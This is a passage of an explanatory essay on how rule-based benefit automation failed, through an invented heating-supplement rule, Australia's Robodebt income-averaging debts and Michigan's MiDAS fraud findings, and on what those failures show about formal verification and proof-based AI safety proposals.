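# What Failures of Rule-Based Government Automation Show About Proof-Based AI Decisions

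## Rule-based decision systems and what a proof shows

Governments use software to work out who receives a benefit, who owes the state money and who has claimed dishonestly. Much of this software applies rules that officials and programmers fixed in advance, such as an income limit or a minimum age, to each person's record. Such software is a *deterministic system*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. An *eligibility engine* is software that applies benefit rules to a person's data and decides entitlement. In some agencies an official then confirms the result. When no official does so and the computer's finding legally binds the person, this is called *auto-adjudication*.

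Some researchers who want to make advanced AI safe propose relying on the same kind of explicit logic. In a family of proposals called *guaranteed safe AI*, an AI system would need a proof that it is safe relative to a *specification* (an exact statement of what a program is supposed to do) and a *world model* (a formal description of how the environment responds to the system's actions). Benefit software is much simpler, and agencies have rarely proved anything about it. But it has written rules and steps that an investigator can in principle retrace, and governments have used it on large numbers of people for years. The reasons it sometimes caused harm are relevant to how much a proof would have helped.

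### One rule, one applicant

This example uses an invented statute of two sentences. A person aged 65 or over who lives alone on a weekly income below £200 receives a heating supplement of £15 a week. A live-in carer does not count when the agency decides whether someone lives alone.

The agency's program works on a record with three fields: the person's age, their weekly income, and the number of residents at their address. The program has four steps.

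1. If the age is below 65, pay 0 and stop.
2. If the income is 200 or more, pay 0 and stop.
3. If the number of residents is not 1, pay 0 and stop.
4. Otherwise pay 15.

Ada Hale is 71 and has £180 a week. The address register lists two residents at Hale's flat. The program refuses the supplement and leaves a *trace*, the record of which rules and data led to the decision:

```
Input    age = 71    income = 180    residents = 2
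Step 1   age below 65?            no    continue
Step 2   income 200 or more?      no    continue
Step 3   residents other than 1?  yes   stop
Output   supplement = 0
```

Anyone who can read can check this, and a second run on the same record will produce the same refusal. Whether the refusal is lawful depends on who the other resident is, but the trace is the same in each of the following three cases. If the other resident is Hale's sister, the refusal is lawful. If it is a live-in carer, Hale qualifies under the statute's second sentence, which the program omits. If it is a son who moved out last spring, the register is out of date and Hale also qualifies.

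### From statute to appeal

The sentence about carers was lost somewhere in turning the statute into a program. In *Cracking the Code*, a working paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, Mohun and Roberts (2020) describe how rules usually become code. Policymakers decide what a rule should achieve, lawyers draft it, politicians adopt it, and delivery teams then work out how to run it. Often, each organisation that needs the rule in code translates it separately. Mohun and Roberts call the resulting mismatch a "translation gap". In the United States, according to Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code*, teams have to reconcile laws, regulations and policy documents that may conflict, and they repeat the work whenever a rule changes.

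An error can enter at any link of the chain:

| Link | What happens there | An error in the heating supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature fixes who qualifies | Nobody thinks of carers |
| Policy | The agency settles how to read the statute | Guidance treats everyone at an address as a resident |
| Specification | Analysts state exactly what the program must do | "Lives alone" becomes "residents = 1" |
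| Code | Programmers write the steps | Step 1 turns away people aged exactly 65 |
| Data | The agency fills in the record | The register still lists the son |
| Decision | The agency pays or refuses, and tells the person | The letter gives the result and no reason |
| Appeal | Someone else reviews the decision | The letter misstates the deadline |

Programmers can encode the wrong rules without bad intent. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers inevitably alter rules when they embed them in code, and that neither the public nor the courts can review the changes. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in early American benefit systems mostly to mistake or inattention.

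Britain's Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, provides a real example similar to Hale's case. Its software automatically counts carer's allowance, a separate benefit, as income and lowers the award. Drawing on research by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), Mears (2024) reports in *You reap what you code* that when someone already on Universal Credit starts to receive carer's allowance, the software does not use the same information to add the extra sum due to carers. The calculation is consistent, and the claimant loses money each time it runs. Mears also found unlawful decisions with other causes: software whose structure did not match the legislation, designs that led staff into repeated errors, and staff who misapplied the law independently of the software.

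A long chain also raises the question of whose intentions the program should meet. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper on computers and accidental nuclear war, Smith (1985) imagined a people that wants peace, a president who takes this to mean strong defence, and a department that takes defence to mean nuclear weapons. The chain continues down to a technician who must write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program can do exactly what the technician intended, even if that differs from what the people wanted. In benefit administration, the programmer at the end of the chain works from a contract or a ticket that is several interpretations removed from the statute.

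One response is *rules as code*, the practice of publishing or maintaining laws and regulations in a form that computers can execute. Supporters hope that having policy staff and developers write one official version together will narrow the gap between policy and delivery, a case Kennan (2022) makes for the United States in *Envisioning a Federal Rules as Code Approach to Public Benefits Eligibility*. The idea goes back to attempts to write statutes as logic programs. New Zealand, Denmark, France and Australia have all taken steps towards it, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that most of the work is still at the pilot stage and concentrated on prescriptive rules such as benefit eligibility and tax. A single official version means that organisations don't each have to translate the rules into code, but any misreading in it reaches every organisation that relies on it. Mohun and Roberts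 list how to find and correct errors in coded rules as an open question.

Many statutes cannot be fully translated into fixed rules because they give officials *discretion*, a legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing a person's circumstances. If an official may waive the income limit in cases of hardship, the three fields of Hale's record are no longer enough to determine the answer. Analysts must then leave the power out, send the case to a person, or replace the power with a fixed test, which changes the law.

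### What formal verification proves

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification under stated assumptions. Write P for the program, x for an input, A for the assumptions and S for the specification. The proof establishes:

∀x: A(x) ⇒ S(x, P(x))

A proof shows that for every input x that meets the assumptions A, the program's output P(x) satisfies the specification S. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a version with one condition on the program's starting state and another on its final state. They add that their formula covers only runs that finish, so showing that a program finishes requires a separate proof.

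For the heating supplement, let A require that all three fields hold numbers. Let S require a payment of 15 if age ≥ 65, income < 200 and residents = 1, and a payment of 0 otherwise. The proof has two cases, because every record either stops at step 1, 2 or 3 or reaches step 4. In the first case, the record fails one of the conditions in S, so S requires 0, and the program pays 0. In the second case, the record has passed all three tests, so S requires 15, and the program pays 15.

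Larger programs need software for this, usually a *solver*, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. The solver searches for a record that meets A but for which the program pays a different amount from the one in S. If no such record can exist, the formula holds. Programming languages such as Dafny have this procedure built in. According to *DafnyCert* (2026), the developer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs, and the solver checks the code against those conditions.

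The proof covers every possible record, while a test suite, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes, tries only finitely many. If the program had wrongly rejected people aged exactly 65, a tester might never have tried that age, but the solver would have found the error. Engineers have completed such proofs for real systems, including a C compiler and seL4, the core of an operating system.

If Hale's second resident is a carer, the proof is still valid, because S leaves out carers just as the program does. Smith argued that a proof of correctness establishes only "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions, either of which may be wrong. In Smith's example, a program must split a number C into two factors, under the specification A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7, but its proof is valid because the specification allows either pair.

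Specifications that require too little are a common form of the problem. An agency worried about overpayment might specify only that nobody with an income of £200 or more receives the supplement. A program that refuses every applicant meets that specification. In an example from *claimcheck* (2026), the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, so a program that always returns an empty list passes. Language models make such mistakes when they do *autoformalization*, the machine translation of ordinary language into formal logic. In one case from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a task called for pairs of numbers with no common factor, but a model's specification checked only that the two were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

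Suppose instead that the son has moved out. The proof is still correct about Hale's record, where residents = 2 and the payment is therefore 0. To conclude anything about Hale, A must also contain the assumption that the number in the field equals the number of people who live in the flat. No calculation on the record can confirm that assumption, so someone has to ask Hale or visit the flat.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what its proofs take for granted, including the correctness of about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as the formal model predicts. It adds that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people must check these by other means. Smith gives the example of the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which reported a large Soviet missile attack in October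 1960 because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signals. A proof would not have helped, because the designers had not thought of the moon and would have left it out of the specification too.

Assumptions can also be so narrow that a proof establishes almost nothing. Zhai and colleagues had AI agents write specifications for small programs. For a loop that adds numbers, some agents proved a claim only for inputs of zero or less, which left out every case of interest. The equivalent here would be a proof only for records with residents = 1, which would be valid but would not cover Hale.

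Engineers therefore separate verification, which covers the link from specification to code in the chain above, from *validation*, which checks that the specification states what the law or the people affected require. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes validation as trying to ensure that "the right product is built". *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes the same distinction for software that AI agents write, and leaves it to humans to approve the fit between requirements and specification.

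Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that written requirements match what people want, or that a model of the environment matches the environment. People know much that they never state, and they discover some of their wishes only when they see a system misbehave. Benefit law is in one respect easier to validate than the commercial software that Krentsel and colleagues have in mind, because a legislature has already written down its intent. A lawyer who compared S with the heating statute would notice the missing carer in minutes, but would learn nothing about the son from that comparison. Zhai and colleagues tested an AI auditor on 24 small packages of code and proof. Every proof succeeded, but 12 of the packages contained a planted defect. The auditor found all 12 defects and passed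 all 12 sound packages. The sample was small, though, and the errors were planted. A real benefit code is also much longer than two sentences, and it changes as courts reinterpret it and legislatures amend it.

### Determinism, trace, disclosure, explanation and proof

People who praise rule-based systems as "transparent" often run together several properties that come apart in practice.

A deterministic system does not have to keep a trace. An article extract on The Living Library describes government systems from the early 2000s that had no audit trails, so nobody could review the facts and law behind a decision. Hale's program could just as easily print "0" and discard the rest. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll sets a higher standard, under which records must also show how people built the system and for what purpose. Hale's trace falls short of that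 standard because it shows that step 3 stopped the claim but not who decided that "lives alone" means one name on a register.

An agency can keep a full trace of a decision without showing any of it to the person affected. Mears found that when the British government changes a Universal Credit award, the new payment statement overwrites the old one in the claimant's online account, so the claimant cannot compare the two. The source code is not public either, and CPAG's *You reap what you code Rule of Law scorecard* (2023) recommends that the government publish it.

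Publication would help experts more than claimants. In a talk titled *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. If the agency sent Hale the five lines of trace, Hale would learn that "residents" was not 1. An explanation would add that the number came from the address register, that the register may be wrong, and that carers do not count as residents. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) warns that technical explanations tend to describe how a mechanism ran and neglect whether it was fit for its purpose.

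A good explanation of one refusal proves nothing about how the program treats anyone else, and a proof can exist without any explanation. A *proof certificate* is a proof, attached to a program or an output, that another party can check by machine. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that AI agents attach a certificate to selected actions before carrying them out. In some versions, the checker learns none of the private data involved. Hale could receive such a certificate, confirm on a home computer that the refusal complied with the agency's formal policy, and still not know why it happened. Gabbay states that the certificate does not show that the specification is the right one.

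### Three claims to test

The case for decisions by checkable logic contains three separate claims:

1. It makes a system follow its rules.
2. It prevents harm.
3. It secures accountability.

The best supported of these claims is that the approach makes a system follow its rules, at least where someone has carried out a proof. Determinism alone doesn't ensure this, because a deterministic program with a bug makes the same error every time it gets the same input.

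But harm depends on S and on A. AI researchers call a system "aligned" when it does what people want of it. Hale's program is aligned with its written rules but not with the legislature that exempted carers. Its consistency increases the harm, because it refuses every pensioner with a live-in carer, whereas a mixed group of officials would have refused only some. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which favours deterministic execution of legal rules over the judgement of language models, concedes that the guarantees are "only as good as the rules they operate on".

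*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) asks for records of the relevant facts at each decision, the options considered and the results, so that whoever is responsible can give an account to someone entitled to hear it. Hale's trace supplies part of that record. Accountability also requires an official with a duty to give reasons and the power to correct the register, and an appeal body willing to question what the register says. Citron observed that hearing officers tend to assume the computer is infallible. A certificate of correctness could well strengthen that habit, and it would not help Hale if the officer took it as evidence that two people live in the flat.

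## Australia's Robodebt scheme and income averaging

Robodebt is the nickname of an automated system that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare payments. Software compared the earnings that welfare recipients declared with those their employers reported to the tax office, and the government demanded repayment when the difference suggested an overpayment. The software often calculated the debt by *income averaging*, spreading a person's income evenly over a year or another long period. The government later admitted that averaging alone was not a legal basis for these debts.

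The most detailed inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an independent investigation led by Catherine Holmes that could compel witnesses to give evidence. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme and paid benefits through its Centrelink service, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit policy. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, lists several names for successive versions of the scheme, including the Online Compliance Intervention, which began in 2016.

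### From tax record to debt

Under the Social Security Act 1991, the benefits in question depended on a person's income in each fortnight, and recipients reported their income every fortnight. The Commission's overview and the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a judgment in a class action over the scheme, describe the procedure:

1. Human Services obtained from the tax office the income that each employer had reported for a person in a financial year.
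2. Software compared this figure with what the person had declared to Centrelink.
3. Where the two differed, the software sent a letter telling the person to confirm or update the income by a deadline.
4. If the person did not reply, accepted the tax-office figure or could not explain the difference, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights of the employment period. For a full year, that meant dividing by 26.
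5. The software recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned the average in every fortnight, and treated any excess payment as a debt.
6. It sent a debt notice, in many cases with a 10 per cent penalty.
7. The government collected the money from current benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, or sent debt collectors.

Robodebt was a form of auto-adjudication for people who never replied, because the process could run from the first comparison to the debt notice without any official making a decision.

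Before Robodebt, the comparison with tax records already produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk, according to Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. Richard Glenn was then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by four of the Ombudsman's staff (Meers, Durvasula and colleagues), describes how an officer investigated each case. The officer asked the person for payslips. If these did not arrive or left questions open, the officer generally used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, then typed the fortnightly figures into a debt calculator. Guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried every possible way to find the person's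 actual income, and included a warning that averaging could make a debt too high or too low.

Robodebt kept the existing method of calculation but changed its inputs. Human Services stopped asking employers for records, left recipients to find their own payslips, and averaged their income whenever they did not provide them. This saved so much staff time that the department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17. From July 2015, a year before the online system began, staff had applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. The fault was therefore already in the rule before automation applied it to many more people.

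### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, Robin Tate earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a financial year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no income. Tate reports all of this accurately, but the employer told the tax office that the job lasted the whole year. In this example, the full benefit is more than A$510 a fortnight. The first A$150 of income in a fortnight leaves the benefit unchanged (the *free area*), and every further dollar reduces it by 60 cents (the *taper*).

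```
Annual income           13 × 2,000             = 26,000
Averaged income         26,000 ÷ 26            =  1,000 a fortnight
Reduction in benefit    0.60 × (1,000 − 150)   =    510 a fortnight
Debt                    13 × 510               =  6,630
```

The correct debt is zero, because Tate earned nothing in the 13 fortnights on benefit and was entitled to the full payment in each. The government would still demand A$7,293, including the 10 per cent penalty.

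The result depends heavily on one field in the employer's return, the dates of employment. If the employer had given exact dates, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights of work and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who received benefits all year and concealed A$2,000 earned in one fortnight would average about A$77 a fortnight, which is within the free area, so the software would calculate no debt. Glenn noted that averaging favoured some people and overstated the debts of others.

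Let yᵢ be a person's income in fortnight i, and let r(y) = 0.6 × max(0, y − 150) be the reduction in benefit, in dollars. The Act required a reduction of r(yᵢ) for each fortnight on benefit. Robodebt used r(Y/n), where Y is the total income the employer reported and n is the number of fortnights in the employment period. The two amounts are certain to match only if the person earned the same amount in every fortnight or never earned more than $150 in a fortnight.

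Many people on benefits do not earn steadily. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, gives students as an example in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A student who works full time over the summer and studies on benefit from March has an income much like Tate's.

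### Why a reproducible calculation gave an unlawful debt

The four lines are a complete trace with correct arithmetic, so anyone with Tate's tax record could repeat the calculation and reach A$6,630. But the Act allowed a debt only if Tate had received a benefit without being entitled to it. Entitlement depended on Tate's income in particular fortnights, and the tax record contained no evidence about any particular fortnight.

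In formal verification, the error could be in the specification or in an assumption behind the proof. A specification that required averaged income would misstate the Act. If the specification instead required actual fortnightly income, a proof that the averaging program met it would have to assume that each person had earned at a constant rate, which was false for many of them.

Human Services made recipients supply the missing evidence. Previously an officer had to establish that a debt existed, but under Robodebt the person had to disprove it, sometimes for a job held five years earlier. At the start of the scheme, the department's website advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The Royal Commission found that staff had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond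 online.

The department therefore treated a failure to reply as evidence of a debt, and it had reason to expect that many people would not reply. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. People who replied could also end up with a debt, because the letter asked them to confirm their annual income. Some confirmed it because the figure was correct, and the software then averaged it. By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

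One complainant, whom Glenn calls Ms D, had worked casually for three employers. She had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not find out how to enter them, so she accepted the tax-office figure. She received a debt of A$2,203.24, which staff cut to A$332.21 after seeing the payslips. Mr S, a casual security guard, had his debt reduced from A$3,777.43 to zero.

Glenn defended the principle behind such decisions, which is that an agency decides on the best information it has and can decide again when it gets more. That reasonably describes much administrative work, but here the agency had legal powers to obtain better information and had chosen not to use them. Joel Townsend, who directs Monash University's law clinics, told LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, that an annual income figure cannot satisfy an agency about what someone earned in any given past fortnight. The government's lawyers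 eventually took the same view.

### The advice before the launch

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that the Act required the use of actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. Policy advice from the same period added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

In February 2015 Human Services sent ministers a paper proposing the scheme. It reported that Social Services thought the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the legislative change. By 3 March the version intended for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

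A rule that fits in one line is easy to compare with a statute. The lawyers made that comparison before the scheme existed and found the problem. This was validation in the sense of the previous section, and it worked, but it did not stop the scheme because the Cabinet paper left out both the rule and the lawyers' doubts about it. A trace of how an individual debt was calculated would not have recorded that omission.

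### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The system began full operation in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By December, newspapers were reporting plainly wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister to explain how averaging caused them. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in January 2017.

Glenn reported in April that the business rules were clear, that the system was "auditable", and that it could raise accurate debts if the information entered was correct. Glenn also reported that the debts were accurate given the information available when the department made each decision. Glenn criticised the letters, the online system and the lack of help for recipients, and asked whether anyone had modelled how many debts would be overstated, which nobody had done. Glenn suggested testing a sizeable sample of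 debts and reconsidering who should bear the risk when information was incomplete.

Glenn explained that the 20 per cent error rate critics had complained of counted people who received a letter, accounted for the difference and never had a debt. He said the share was similar under the manual process. The correction was fair, but it did not show how many of the debts raised against people who had not replied were wrong.

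The Ombudsman's inquiry did not settle whether averaging was lawful. According to the Royal Commission, Social Services first gave the Ombudsman new internal advice that allowed averaging "as a last resort" and cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document and said that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. This was untrue, because the proposal had always included that opportunity. The Ombudsman then decided not to question the legality of averaging in the report.

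Because the calculation was traceable, Glenn could examine its rules and establish that it followed them. To judge whether the rules complied with the Act, however, Glenn needed legal advice that officials controlled. Ministers and departments later cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on recommendations about usability, transparency and fairness. Human Services had persuaded the office to leave legality out of that report as well.

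The software also made errors in applying its rules. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. These faults attracted attention and repairs, but the repairs did not change the averaging, which worked as its designers intended.

### Tribunals and courts

A recipient could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Few were well placed to appeal, because the debt notices did not explain the calculation and the department's records, which existed mainly for the government's use, made it very hard to reconstruct. Some still succeeded. The Federal Court of Australia counted about 29 decisions up to 30 May 2017 that rejected averaged tax data as a basis for a debt. LSJ reports that one of them, dated 8 March 2017, explicitly found the method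 unlawful.

Once a tribunal member knew how the software had calculated a debt, the lack of evidence was easy to see. Human Services corrected the individual debt but kept using the rule. It did not appeal, which would have brought the question before a higher tribunal or a court. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so later appellants could make little use of the reasoning in earlier successful appeals. In 2018, one of these decisions and an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, prompted Social Services to consult a law firm. In August the firm gave draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Social Services never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

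Two Federal Court cases in 2019 changed the government's position. In the first, Masterton, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the debt. Human Services could defend the method in court or recalculate the debt from other evidence. It recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case. A deterministic system makes such a recalculation easy, because staff can enter better data and get a different answer without conceding anything about the rule.

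In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings over the same period. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. On 27 November, in the second case, Amato, it consented to a declaration that the debt was invalid, so the court did not have to decide the point after a contested trial.

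### Cancelling the debts together

Recipients had started a class action on the day of the November announcement. The Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the claim for repayment, and in May 2020 the government promised to refund everything it had collected on averaged debts and cancel the rest. It settled the class action in November 2020 for a further A$112 million, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021.

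The court's declaration covered the whole class. A decision that someone owed a debt was invalid if four conditions held:

- the person's benefit depended on fortnightly income;
- the government assumed a higher income for a fortnight than the person had reported;
- it relied only on tax-office data, with no evidence of constant earnings or other support;
- it obtained the higher figure by averaging over a longer period.

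These conditions all concern how the government reached its decision, which its own records could show. None of them requires anyone to find out what the person earned.

The best evidence in the Robodebt case for decisions by fixed rules is that every averaged debt had the same defect. A few payslips and a division by 26 were enough to demonstrate it. The Council of Social Service described the fault three months after the full launch, without needing the source code. One legal conclusion could invalidate hundreds of thousands of debts. If officers had judged each case individually, some well and some badly, a reviewer would probably have had to reopen every file.

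The remedy was still slow and expensive. It came three years after the Council's letter, and the court called the work of identifying and refunding the debts a huge programme. Many cases were mixed. Some people had received an averaged debt that staff later recalculated from payslips, and others had sent payslips at once and never had an averaged debt. The parties recognised these categories only in about June 2020. The cancellation also covered people who may have been overpaid, since the government had argued that some class members owed money on a proper calculation.

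### How many people and how much money

Published figures differ largely because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 866,857 | Possible overpayments from 2010–11 to 2012–13 that the scheme set out to review. These were discrepancies, not proven debts | Royal Commission |
| About 648,000 people | Everyone in the original class action, including people whose debts came from payslips or bank statements | Federal Court of Australia |
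| About 433,000 people, at least A$1.763 billion | People against whom the government asserted averaged debts, and the total it asserted | Federal Court of Australia |
| About 381,000 people, A$751 million | Those from whom it collected money on such debts, and the amount collected | Federal Court of Australia |
| About 202,000 people | Class members who received nothing from the 2021 settlement because their final debts did not rest on averaging | Federal Court of Australia |

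The A$751 million is money collected on the A$1.763 billion of debts, so the two should not be added. The Commission's figures are slightly lower, at A$746 million refunded and A$1.751 billion written off. The Australian Greens party's page *Robodebt* gives 453,000 people, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000 victims. The court's 433,000 is the safest figure for people with unlawful debts, because the judgment links it to income averaging.

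Estimates of the cost vary for similar reasons. The government had expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to the Australian Greens, the Commission put the scheme's net cost at A$565 million. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure may combine the cancelled debts and the two class-action settlements, which total about A$2.42 billion. If so, most of it is debt the government had no lawful basis to claim.

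### Who answered for it

When Justice Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he called Robodebt a massive failure of public administration but found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a blunder over a conspiracy as the explanation.

The Royal Commission had far more evidence, including over 958,000 documents from the government and testimony from 115 witnesses. Its 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and described dishonesty and collusion to conceal its lack of a legal basis. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the warning about legislation had disappeared. It also found that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies had not hindered the scheme. The records behind these findings were emails, briefings and drafts. They are closer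 to Kroll's standard of traceability, which covers how and why people built a system, than to the trace of any single debt.

Because of the new documents, two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought in September 2024 to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They wanted to claim misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires an official to have known of, or been recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of an act and the resulting harm. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, which Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said would be the largest class-action settlement in Australian history (Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*).

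The Federal Court of Australia approved the agreement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs, on top of the earlier A$112 million. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 people have registered. Those who paid more than they owed can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. The agreement also covers people with a psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. Justice Beach thought the misfeasance case was particularly strong for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known, but no court will try it because of the settlement.

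The Commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. *Operation Myrtleford* found that the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

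Both findings concern people who hid the legal problem from those whose job was to check the scheme, which bears on what more openness about software could achieve. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider a body that would audit such systems for fairness and technical faults. Glenn had examined Robodebt's business rules in 2017 and accepted them. Publishing the rules would have made them available to lawyers who did not rely on the departments' reading of the Act. Australia is now planning a law on automated decisions, and its welfare agencies have since had to deal with a separate set of unlawful payment cancellations.

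## Automated fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency averaged people's earnings much as Robodebt did, and accused many of them of fraud. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), started running in October 2013. Until August 2015, it could issue a finding of fraud, set a penalty and start seizing money without any staff member making a decision.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ordered MiDAS after the 2008 recession. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The contract to build the system was worth more than $47 million. At about the same time, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated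 fraud, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

Two rulings in a lawsuit over MiDAS describe the procedure. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* in 2020, and a federal appeals court issued *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* in 2023. In the 2023 judgment, Judge Batchelder's partial dissent gives the most detail.

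1. A former employer objected to someone's claim, or MiDAS compared the person's benefits with the wages employers had reported for each quarter. The search went back six years.
2. In the wage comparison, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages by 13 and treated the person as having earned that amount in every week.
3. If the result conflicted with the claim, MiDAS sent a questionnaire. People who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to reply, and others had 14.
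4. If no reply arrived in time, or if the person chose certain answers, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency.
5. It then sent three separate notices. The first explained the supposed overpayment, the second announced the fraud, and the third demanded repayment and a penalty of two to four times the benefits, depending on whether they reached $500.
6. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, the finding became final. Interest ran at 1 per cent a month, compounded daily, which adds about 62 per cent in four years.
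7. If the person did not pay, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

Kevin Grifka, whose case Undark describes, earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing a job in early February. The agency divided this amount by the 13 weeks in the quarter and claimed that Grifka had earned $723.62 in every week, including the weeks without work.

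Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Her former employer reported that she had quit voluntarily, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case. MiDAS posted the questionnaire to her online account, but she did not reply. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. It reversed the finding in 2017, after she had gone through bankruptcy.

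### Silence as proof of intent

A finding of fraud required both an overpayment and an intention on the claimant's part that caused it, according to another ruling in the same case, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*. MiDAS applied a different test:

```
Law      fraud = overpaid AND intended to mislead
MiDAS    fraud = flagged AND (no reply OR one of three answers)
```

A flag could come from averaged wages, as with Grifka, or from an employer's mistake, so it did not establish an overpayment. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit a cleaning job, and in 2014 the agency billed her for more than $13,000. At a hearing in late 2019, the employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

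Intent was the larger gap. The district court found that MiDAS had no programming that could determine whether someone had intentionally misled the agency. The software used the questionnaire instead. The first question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and MiDAS ignored the answer "No". The second asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits, and offered eight choices:

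| Reply to the second question | What MiDAS did |
|---|---|
| Needed the money; someone else reported for me; someone else filed my claim | Found fraud |
| Had not yet received the pay; reported net pay; did not understand how to report; thought the employer reported it | Found an overpayment by mistake |
| Other | Left the case out of automatic decision |
| No reply by the deadline | Found fraud |

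None of the choices let claimants say that they had met the conditions for benefits. An honest claimant who ticked "I needed the money", which must be true of most unemployed people, received a finding of fraud.

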